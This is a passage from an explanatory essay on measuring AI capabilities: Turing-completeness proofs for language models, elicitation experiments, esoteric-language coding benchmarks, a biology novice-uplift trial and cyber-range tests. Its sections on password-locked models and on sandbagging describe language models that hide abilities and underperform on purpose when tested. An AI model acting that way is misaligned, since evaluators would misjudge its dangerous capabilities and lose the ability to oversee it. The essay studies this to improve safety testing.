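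This can take a very long prompt. For functions with a limited slope on a ten-dimensional domain, Hsu and Lai's error bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/6), where n is the number of samples, so halving it takes about 64 times as many samples. Their method also needs a new prompt for each function, whereas Lewandowski and colleagues can use one codebook for every program.

### What the decoding loop adds

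Cui and colleagues object to most earlier proofs because deployed models have a fixed context window and fixed precision. A proof that lets either grow with the input describes a different transformer for each input length. They credit an earlier blog post by Hessameddin Akhlaghpour, *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?*, which called such claims misleading.

For a fixed model, they show that the power of the whole system depends on how the software handles text that outgrows the window:

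| How the software handles long text | What the system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a short summary | No more than a finite automaton |
| Reads from the front and adds one token at the end | As much as a Turing machine whose tape is proportional to the input |
| Does the same, but can add two tokens | Everything a Turing machine can |
| Lets the model read and write an external memory | Everything a Turing machine can |

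A system that relies only on summaries can't, for example, check whether arbitrarily long texts are palindromes. Coding assistants often summarise long conversations, but many can also save files and run programs. Cui and colleagues note that if the software can run Python, the system is Turing complete whatever model it contains.

The loop that Lewandowski and colleagues use is mechanical. It moves a window and appends whatever the model produces without examining the program, much like the timer that could replace a person clicking through PowerPoint. But it is still an addition to ordinary decoding. Language models learn to predict the token that comes directly after the text in the window, while this loop puts the output at the end of a string that may be much longer than the window. Schuurmans and colleagues admit that this may seem peculiar. The model and the loop are universal together,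 so calling universality "intrinsic" to language model decoding goes too far.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, reach a similar division with a different argument. They prove that no single transformer with finite precision can do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought, because its numerical labels for positions eventually repeat and small attention weights round to zero. Unlimited precision doesn't entirely solve the problem. In a transformer with L layers, changing one earlier token in an input of n tokens changes the output by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, so a single digit in a long enough text has almost no influence on the output.

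The Llama 4 result is consistent with this because the model receives only the same system prompt and two symbols at each step, while the software keeps the long string outside the context window. Qiao and colleagues likewise prove that an agent, which they define as a combination of transformers, a memory and a few simple tools, can simulate any Turing machine.

### How long runs hold up

The proof for Llama 4 covers runs of any length, but only if the model responds to each pair in exactly the same way every time. A single wrong symbol can ruin everything after it. If the model made one error per million steps on average, it would have only about a 38% chance of completing one right move on a string of 100 symbols, and the move would take 11 days at one step per second. Checking the rules one at a time establishes universality, but it doesn't show that anyone could finish a useful program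 this way.

Qiao and colleagues tested a more practical loop on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. In one version, the model had to solve the whole expression in a single response, with room to reason. In the other, the model repeatedly chose the next operation and calculated its result, which the software wrote back into the expression. On expressions with 30 operations, the loop raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air.

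With the loop, GLM4.5-air's accuracy over all the expressions rose from 73% to 83%. Mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but responses that were cut off or in the wrong format rose from 11 to 90. On short expressions, the loop sometimes didn't improve accuracy or even lowered it, since every extra call is another chance to make a mistake. The agent in the experiment still got about one expression in six wrong, whereas the proof describes a universal agent that never errs.

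Researchers can avoid these errors by setting the weights directly. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) presents software that turns the description of a Turing machine into the weights of a transformer or recurrent network, without training. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that suitable weights exist for every Turing machine. The transformer evaluates each step of the machine as a circuit of logic gates, and a loop repeats the process. Engineers have also built an interpreter for WebAssembly, the machine language Mitropoulos used for Doom, into a transformer's weights. These projects show which programs people can build into a transformer, but not what a model trained on text will do.

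### Why universality can't rank models

A 4-gram model does little more than stitch together likely patterns, yet it too is universal in the extended loop, so universality does not show that a model does more than this. Some writers still treat universality as evidence of a model's quality. Poggio and Buchet (2026), in *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, use it to answer the charge that language models only stitch together likely patterns. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more narrowly that there is no fundamental reason why transformers could not keep track of changing values. This is reasonable for a transformer with enough memory, but it does not show how well any particular model keeps track of them.

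Llama 4, a small random network and a table of word sequences are all computationally universal. A buyer or safety tester therefore can't use universality to judge which of two models is more capable.

The claim that training adds only programmability is correct about which functions a system can compute with unlimited time and memory, but training also changes how much a model of a given size can store. In Zhong and Andreas's memorisation test, a fully trained transformer learned 81% of the table, while one with frozen inner layers learned 5%. Zhong and Andreas also trained only the embeddings of some models on simple stories, and these models wrote grammatical but largely nonsensical text. A user could supply the missing knowledge in a prompt, but only if they already had it.

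Blaming every failure on the prompt has a similar problem. Suppose Llama 4 fails to plan a delivery route. Its universality guarantees that some input would make it find one, namely the 1,857 rules followed by a route-planning program encoded for the 15-state machine. But somebody would have to write that program first, and Llama 4 would be running a planner in the same sense that TypeScript's type checker ran Doom. The reports that models couldn't plan were about what happens when a user describes a problem and asks for a plan, which the proof doesn't cover.

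Lewandowski and colleagues recognise that a suitable prompt may be very hard to find, so they propose judging models by their programmability, but they don't provide a scale for measuring it. One way to make the idea precise is to state an elicitation budget, meaning the time, money, skill and access that someone may use to search for a capability. Without a budget, every universal model counts as having every computable capability. Cui and colleagues similarly ask theorists to state the resources a model needs and to consider whether it can learn a solution and use it reliably.

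## Experiments on how much of a model's ability testing brings out

A language model's test score depends partly on how hard the testers try. Researchers can measure this by starting with the same model and varying the prompt, the tools, the amount of computation or the further training. If the model fails under every method they try, they can't easily tell whether it lacks the ability or they haven't found the right method yet.

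### Abilities hidden behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got round this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained models to solve problems well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password. Because they could measure the score with the password, they knew how much performance there was to recover.

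The locked models were small, with about seven billion weights each. The main experiments covered four tasks: writing code (3,837 problems), mathematics (12,500), explaining the mistake in a piece of code (3,726) and multiple-choice exam questions (15,439). The researchers used 30% of the problems for elicitation and measured the results on a separate 20%.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on examples, worked very well when the examples were good. For tasks with long answers, one worked solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions were not much better than four. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information.

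Poor examples were less effective. When the solutions came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their performance with the password, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. A low score after such training is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

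They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from being marked right or wrong, with no worked solutions. This recovered most of the ability in code and code explanation, but did much worse in mathematics. The locked model imitated a weak model, Pythia-1B, which hardly ever found a right answer in mathematics, so there was little success to reward. Models locked to produce random text didn't recover at all.

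The study provides little evidence about prompting, because the model was designed to perform weakly on ordinary prompts without the password, and the researchers had made no special effort to protect the lock against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's training. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, compared prompting with fine-tuning and added a tougher lock that disrupts the model's internal activity. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions under both kinds of lock, but only fine-tuning recovered the ability to write code under the tougher one.

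An artificial lock may be easier to break than a natural one. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained some very small models in the locked state from the beginning, on a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. Unlocking them took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models that had first learned the task openly, but the number was still small. The success rates here are probably optimistic, because a real model's hidden abilities might depend on context in more complicated ways than whether a password is present.

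### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a model that improves may have learned the task during the test. A prompt can also supply the ability being tested. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. It's reasonable to ask a model to translate French words like a professional translator, but not to give it a French–English dictionary. Giving Llama 4 an encoded route-planning program is also unreasonable.

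The amount of fine-tuning a model needs is one clue to how much of a skill it already had. Nobody learns to program from one worked solution, so a model that goes from poor to good at programming after training on one must have had most of the skill already.

Transfer between subjects is better evidence. The researchers locked one model on both mathematics and code, then fine-tuned it on examples from only one of them. Performance usually recovered on the other too, even when the two had different passwords. Worked mathematics problems can't have taught the model to program. However, examples from a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the locked ones.

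Locked models trained on Llama 7B's answers outscored Llama 7B, so they weren't just copying it. Even training on the weak model's own answers slightly raised the score on two of the four tasks, which is hard to explain as the models learning new skills.

When nobody has deliberately hidden an ability, testers have no password that would reveal how well the model can perform. They could instead give the same training to a similar model that they have good reason to think lacks the ability. If that model improves just as much, the training is probably teaching the ability rather than bringing out one that was already there.

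The distinction between teaching a model a new ability and unlocking one it already has matters less when users can download the model's weights, because they can do both. A tester then needs to know how much data, money and skill it takes to reach a dangerous level of ability either way.

### Eighty short problems in obscure languages

In early 2026, *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) seemed to show a large gap in what language models can do. It tested models on 80 short programming problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes, in five obscure languages. Brainfuck has eight commands that act on a row of memory cells. Befunge-98 programs are laid out on a grid and can run in any direction across it. In Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks count, Shakespeare programs read like plays, and Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions.

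All five languages are Turing complete, so each problem has a solution in each language. The universality proof is useful in practice here because it means the testers haven't asked for anything impossible. The models had simply seen very little of these languages. GitHub, where programmers share code, has 684,596 projects labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 11 labelled Shakespeare.

Leading models score 85–95% on standard tests of Python programming, and the best ones solved all 80 of the experiment's problems in Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, the highest score was 11.2%, or nine problems, by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98. No model solved a problem above the easiest of four difficulty levels in any of these languages, and none solved any problem in Whitespace.

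Sharma and Chopra tried five elicitation methods. Every prompt included the language's documentation. Adding three solved examples raised the average by 0.8 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.505). The best method let the model see what its program did and try again, up to five times. Sampling eight answers to each problem helped only a little. They concluded that they had found a real capability ceiling.

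The ceiling depended on the method. The EsoLang-Bench website reported that coding agents, which can run programs and react to the results, scored about twice as high as prompting alone, with OpenAI's Codex reaching 13.8% in Brainfuck. Then, in June, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave agents a workspace where they could keep files and run as many trial programs as they liked. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Two models appear in both papers:

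| Language | GPT-5.4, best of the five methods | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5, best of the five methods | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

Both papers used GPT-5.4 with the same reasoning effort setting, so a newer model can't explain the change. The agent worked through all 80 problems in one session and could reuse its earlier files. It could submit three answers to each problem, and after each one it learned only how many of six hidden tests the program had passed.

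The session logs show that the strongest agents often used this freedom to switch from writing Brainfuck and Befunge-98 directly to writing Python programs that generated the code, though nothing in the prompt suggested this. Some builders of PowerPoint computers similarly generated their slides with code. On one early Brainfuck problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 bytes by hand and failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test. The generator can name memory cells and reuse arithmetic routines, while a person or model writing raw Brainfuck has to track these symbol by symbol.

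GPT-5.4 solved five of the 80 Brainfuck problems with the best of the original methods, 29 when Sharma and colleagues banned generators, and 79 when they allowed them. The workspace and unlimited trial runs seem to account for roughly the first 24 extra problems, and the generators for the next 50. This split is approximate because the two papers differ in other details. Python wasn't essential, since GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with generators written in JavaScript and 79 with generators written in Rust.

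Could weaker models do the same if someone told them how? Sharma and colleagues gave three of them either written advice based on the strong agents' work, or the advice together with a small library of helper code. The table shows how many Brainfuck problems each solved out of 80:

| Model | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
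| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |

The helper code contained routines for tasks such as arithmetic and printing numbers, but no solved problems. It is still closer to the French dictionary than to a reasonable prompt, because writing those routines is much of the difficulty. Sonnet's 64 is therefore best read as the score of Sonnet with the library. Haiku did very poorly with the same library, so the library alone doesn't explain Sonnet's score. Once such a library is available, the higher figure is the relevant one for deciding what Sonnet could be used for.

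The researchers also varied the limit on how many times an agent could run trial programs per problem, starting at three. More runs helped Opus in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, helped Sonnet only in Befunge-98 and did almost nothing for Haiku. A test that allows few runs can therefore hide large differences between models and fail to show which models would benefit from more.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

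A similar argument had broken out over puzzles in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed.

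The models had to list every move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They did well with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to almost nothing at around eight disks, which take 255 moves. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, though they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as evidence of a fundamental limit in the models' reasoning.

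In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the test had measured whether models could write out a long list of moves. At about 10 tokens per move, a full Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks takes roughly 330,000 tokens, but the models could produce only 64,000. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution. They were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate of accuracy.

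Token limits can't explain the collapse at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed well before reaching their limits and suggests that they chose to stop, quoting one answer that ended early "to avoid making this too long". But in a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reported that the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255. Saving space doesn't explain an illegal move at that point. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that token limits were not the main cause of failure, and its budget of 30,000 tokens never cut an answer short.

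Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the typing explanation. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, then started the next prompt from the position it had reached. They made ten runs at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still began to fail at about eight. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse; they struggled from four disks onwards and often moved the same disks back and forth.

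Lawsen's other objection was correct. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without certain people meeting. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the Apple researchers included such cases and counted the models as failing them. They later removed these cases and pointed out that the models had already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, and it solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four. The failures with three pairs were therefore specific to the models in the Apple study.

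The two sides also disagreed about tools. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded programs, comparing the test to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. The restriction makes sense because they wanted to know whether a model can follow a long series of steps by itself. Their result holds up on this narrower point for the models they tested, which failed even when given the algorithm, but it doesn't show what those models could do with a computer.

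Testing a language model with one procedure doesn't show what it could do with a better one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the Tower of Hanoi into very small steps and solves the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also split the puzzle, without much success, so the result depends on how the work is divided and checked.

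### Extra computation, and a protocol for trying harder

Extra computation doesn't always raise a score. Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with versions that don't write a long chain of thought, giving both the same number of tokens to use on repeated attempts. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both scored zero on the hardest ones. Someone who tested only the easy puzzles would have concluded that a longer chain of thought doesn't help.

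Sharma and colleagues found that Opus solved all of the first 20 problems in Befunge-98 with about half the tokens Sonnet used. Opus found a reusable method early, so it needed few tokens for later problems. Raising Sonnet's token budget wouldn't necessarily have closed the gap.

The UK's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, estimates from existing research that elicitation can improve performance as much as training a model with five to twenty times more computation. The techniques it lists include better prompts, tools such as a Python interpreter, choosing the best of several answers, and agent scaffolds, which are programs that lead a model through repeated rounds of work. A quick test may therefore measure a much weaker system than the one users will eventually have, but the estimate can't predict the gain for a particular model. In Shakespeare,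 running the model as an agent raised GPT-5.4's score by 97.5 points and Kimi K2.5's by 1.3.

The institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote the protocol because its teams were running such experiments inconsistently. Researchers have to choose a suitable baseline, decide in advance what kind of analysis to do, and run a pilot study first. They keep the problems used to develop a technique separate from those used to measure it. Otherwise they might tune a prompt to the test questions and mistake the result for a general improvement.

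Testers following the checklist also find and fix gross failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try the known prompting techniques before concluding that a model can't do something. They report techniques that didn't help so that colleagues don't repeat them. A pilot study with an ordinary puzzle-solving program would have revealed the impossible River Crossing cases before any model was tested on them.

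A checklist makes results easier to compare, but it can't show that the search is complete. The institute says elicitation is partly a craft and that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. It also varies the experiments to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A result for a skilled team may be a poor guide to what a beginner would get.

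### What 153 novices got from the models

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of what beginners obtain from models, conducted in a real biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The study lasted eight weeks, from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

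The participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials and methods. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the advantage in cell culture was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, they combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely,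 with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had planned for, which left the trial too small to detect a moderate benefit. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Even if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect, so it doesn't show that the models were useless. The results do make a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely for people like the participants.

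On written tests, models of this period had outscored experts in some areas of biology. One explanation for the contrast is that the participants couldn't get the models' best answers. All had four hours of training in using language models, but 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. In the DNA task, the models frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not notice such mistakes or know what to ask next. However, people who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, so more prompting alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

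Another explanation is that written tests leave out much of laboratory work. Keeping cells free of contamination and judging their health take practice, which skill at writing prompts can't replace. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because these skills are easier to learn by watching.

The trial can't distinguish between the two explanations, because every participant was new to laboratory work and most were also new to getting technical help from a model. A third group of novices, doing the same work with prompts written by an experienced tester, could have helped. Any improvement over the novices who wrote their own prompts would have measured how much poor elicitation lowered results. Any remaining gap between the third group's results and the models' written scores would have reflected the laboratory work itself.

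The result also depends on when the trial was run. The participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 available only in the last weeks, and they had no specialised biology software. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial measured what beginners achieved in the summer of 2025 with a few hours of training, whereas the worst case depends on what the most capable users can elicit.

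## Judging a system by its purpose or by what can be elicited

The argument from accidental Turing completeness to AI models has six steps:

1. The designers of C++ templates and Java's type checker meant them for narrow jobs.
2. Both can nevertheless run any program, given enough memory and a suitable input.
3. Therefore, a system's intended purpose does not limit what it can do.
4. This is also true of AI models.
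5. The good or harm a model does depends on what it can do, whatever its maker intended.
6. Therefore, people should judge a model by what someone can elicit from it, and not by what its maker built it for.

The first three steps are secure, but the fourth needs separate evidence because a proof about a compiler doesn't cover language models. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes Dario Amodei, who worked on the language model GPT-3 at OpenAI. He says OpenAI discovered during training that GPT-3 could speak Italian and write Python, which the company had not anticipated. After the release, it learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript.

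The last two steps are overstated. Harm also depends on who uses a model, for what, and with which safeguards, and the maker's intentions influence all of these. A stated purpose may be the best guide to how most people will use a system, even if it doesn't limit what the system can do.

### Where a compiler and a model differ

A C++ compiler applies exact rules, so Veldhuizen could prove that templates simulate every Turing machine without compiling each one. A language model's ability to translate or program comes from training, not from rules someone wrote. It often varies from one attempt to the next, and testers discover it by trying. If a model solves 90 of 100 arithmetic problems, its score is an estimate of how it would do on similar problems under similar conditions. The proof that even untrained models are universal doesn't change this, because it doesn't concern anything a model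 has learned.

A universal system also requires its user to supply all the know-how. Someone who doesn't know how to write a chess program can't get one out of a type checker. A language model can supply knowledge that its user lacks, sometimes in response to a single sentence. Elicitation is therefore a more serious matter for models than for compilers, but the risk comes from what the model learned in training and has little to do with universality.

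Finally, unlike a compiler, a language model might behave differently when someone is testing it. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging, and AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists it among the areas of risk that OpenAI is still investigating. A low score could therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, that the search was poor, or that the model was sandbagging.

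### What "can" means

Some philosophers hold that a person can do something if she would succeed if she tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this view to AI. They propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and they define trying without assuming that models have intentions.

The word "reliably" excludes luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including a perfect translation, but nobody would say it can translate.

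The condition about trying excludes coincidental successes. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers correctly without adding. Harding and Sharadin would test whether it is adding by changing the question. If it is, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, while replacing "+" with "plus" should not. The answer stays at 57 when the numbers change, so a tester should not count the correct answer as evidence that the model can add.

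Real tests have this problem too. BERT, an earlier language model, scored well on judging whether one sentence follows from another, largely through simple shortcuts such as predicting yes whenever the two sentences shared enough words. Its score fell on examples that researchers wrote so that these shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

Harding and Sharadin say a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. The conditions include the prompt, the tools and the way the software picks tokens. A model that declines to write a phishing email isn't trying to write one, so its refusal doesn't count as a failure. The definition suits safety testers, who want to know what would happen if someone got past the refusals, but it is less useful to a customer whose harmless requests the model keeps refusing.

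The weak point is the phrase "some conditions", because Harding and Sharadin allow any procedure for turning a question into a prompt. A procedure could add 23 and 34 itself, then tell the model to repeat 57. Changing 23 to 24 would change the answer, and rewording the question would not, so the model would appear to be adding. A tester could expose the trick by putting a wrong sum in the prompt, but only if they thought to try it. Putnam's rock raised the same problem, and the remedy is again to require that the procedure be too simple to do the task itself.

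### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish what a creature knows (competence) from what it does on a particular occasion (performance). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the difference with infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats. They apparently expect objects to fall, and may drop their toys because they can't control their hands well.

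Sometimes the ability really is missing. Chimpanzees can't speak English, perhaps only because their vocal tracts are the wrong shape, so researchers tried teaching a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This failure made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability, because signing had removed the most obvious obstacle.

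Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, think researchers apply this distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction, warning that a good score may not reflect real competence but seldom that a bad score may hide it. To avoid arguing about whether a model knows anything, Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions.

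One of their examples is Huginn, an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculation more or fewer times before answering. It had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions Huginn preferred "jars", but after more it preferred "glow sticks", which is correct. A tester who allowed only a few repetitions would have underestimated the model.

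In other cases it is hard to say what counts as an obstacle. Language models did well on puzzles that involve completing a pattern of letter strings, but their scores dropped when researchers rearranged the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without tools. Judging the models' ability still requires deciding whether counting is a separate obstacle or part of solving the puzzle.

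"Ideal conditions", like Harding and Sharadin's "some conditions", has no limit. Given unlimited memory and a perfect prompt, Llama 4 would have the competence to do anything computable.

### A claim in four parts

Both definitions become usable once a claim specifies how much effort and help went into getting the result. A capability claim should have this form:

> System S does task T, at reliability r, within elicitation budget B.

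S is the model and any tools that always come with it. T specifies which problems the claim covers and what counts as success. The reliability r is the proportion of attempts that succeed. B, as before, is the time, money, skill and access allowed for the search.

GPT-5.4's record in Brainfuck shows why a claim about capability must include the budget B. Testers who only prompt the model would conclude that it can't solve short programming problems in this language, which is correct for that budget, but testers who let it work as an agent and write generators would correctly conclude that it can.

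Without a limit on B, even UNIFORM would count as capable. If a correct answer is 20 tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, UNIFORM's chance of producing it in one attempt is about 1 in 10⁹⁴. With unlimited attempts and a way to check the answers, it would eventually succeed. No one could make that many attempts, so UNIFORM fails under every realistic budget.

Reliability also depends on the budget. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent. Someone who can make 60 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. If an attacker can recognise success at once, for example because a stolen password works, a model that usually fails may be good enough. But 60 answers to a medical question are not much use to someone who can't tell which is right. Anyone making a claim about capability should therefore specify whether r is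 the success rate for one attempt or for the whole budget.

Testers who find nothing can use the same form to report that they didn't reach reliability r within budget B, which leaves open what they would achieve with a larger budget.

### Old ciphers

In autumn 2026 people used general-purpose AI models to solve dozens of historical ciphers, as The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* reports. Researchers were already developing specialised AI to break ciphers, but these solutions followed the release of general models. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

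One was an 1809 letter telling one of Napoleon's commanders, Auguste de Marmont, where the other French and allied armies were. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, an engineer named Carter Church gave GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one low-resolution scan of the letter, and had the solution six hours later. The text is about 1,300 signs long and uses 155 different signs. Common letters of the alphabet have several signs each, so a codebreaker can't just look for the most frequent sign.

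GPT-6 Astra searched the web and found a partial key that nobody had connected with this letter. The key gave the meanings of 33 signs, enough to read about a third of the text. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours*, the model worked out the remaining signs with its own program. The program used simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes to a guess and mostly keeps those that improve it.

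The result shows that GPT-6 Astra could read this letter with access to the web and a partial key, but not whether it could have done so without them. It also doesn't show how reliably the model can read such letters, because it is one success with a letter that Church chose while looking for a cipher to demonstrate the model on. Tomokiyo's list is better evidence because it covers many ciphers, but it includes only solutions, so it doesn't show how many attempts failed. He expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data for them.

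Church told reporters that he needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period. He could succeed without expertise partly because the answer was easy to check. A wrong key would almost certainly produce nonsense, and Napoleon's surviving correspondence describes what the letter was supposed to contain. Church also asked Tomokiyo to confirm the result. The novices in Hong and colleagues' biology trial had no comparably quick way to check the DNA sequences that models gave them.

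### A simulated network

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a more systematic test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's first such simulation and no planted way to break in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

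The conditions matter a great deal here. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) quotes the institute as admitting that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, though it did not give them login details. The models therefore started roughly where an attacker would be after getting into the network. The institute had also disabled the safeguards that normally restrict what the models will do for a hacker.

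The table puts both of GPT-6 Astra's results into the four-part form:

| | The 1809 letter | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| System | GPT-6 Astra with web access | GPT-6 Astra with the internet off |
| Task | Read one enciphered letter | Compromise one simulated network, starting from inside |
| Reliability | One success | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Budget | One prompt, one scan, six hours, little knowledge of codebreaking | Safeguards disabled, a median of $429 per successful run |

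GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of only $168. Money is therefore a much smaller obstacle than access, because an ordinary customer can't switch off the safeguards. A real attacker would also have to get into the network first, then evade any security team or finish before it could respond. The institute plans to test models from both outside and inside the network in the next version.

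The favourable conditions narrow the claim, but they don't explain the success by themselves, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed the same test. Eleven runs are too few to show that GPT-6 Astra hardly ever fails, because a model with a true success rate of 76% would still succeed in all 11 about 5% of the time.

The result also depends on the task. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which the model had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the challenges labelled Easy, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. On a set of smaller tasks, it solved 20 of 22 at least once. That figure isn't a success rate per attempt, so readers can't compare it directly with the percentages.

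### The case for intended purpose

The same language model can summarise recipes or rank job applicants. If a regulator applied the rules for hiring software to every system that could be made to rank applicants, the rules would cover every capable language model and every spreadsheet program. With an unlimited elicitation budget, they would also cover C++ compilers and PowerPoint. The regulator would have no way to decide which to inspect first.

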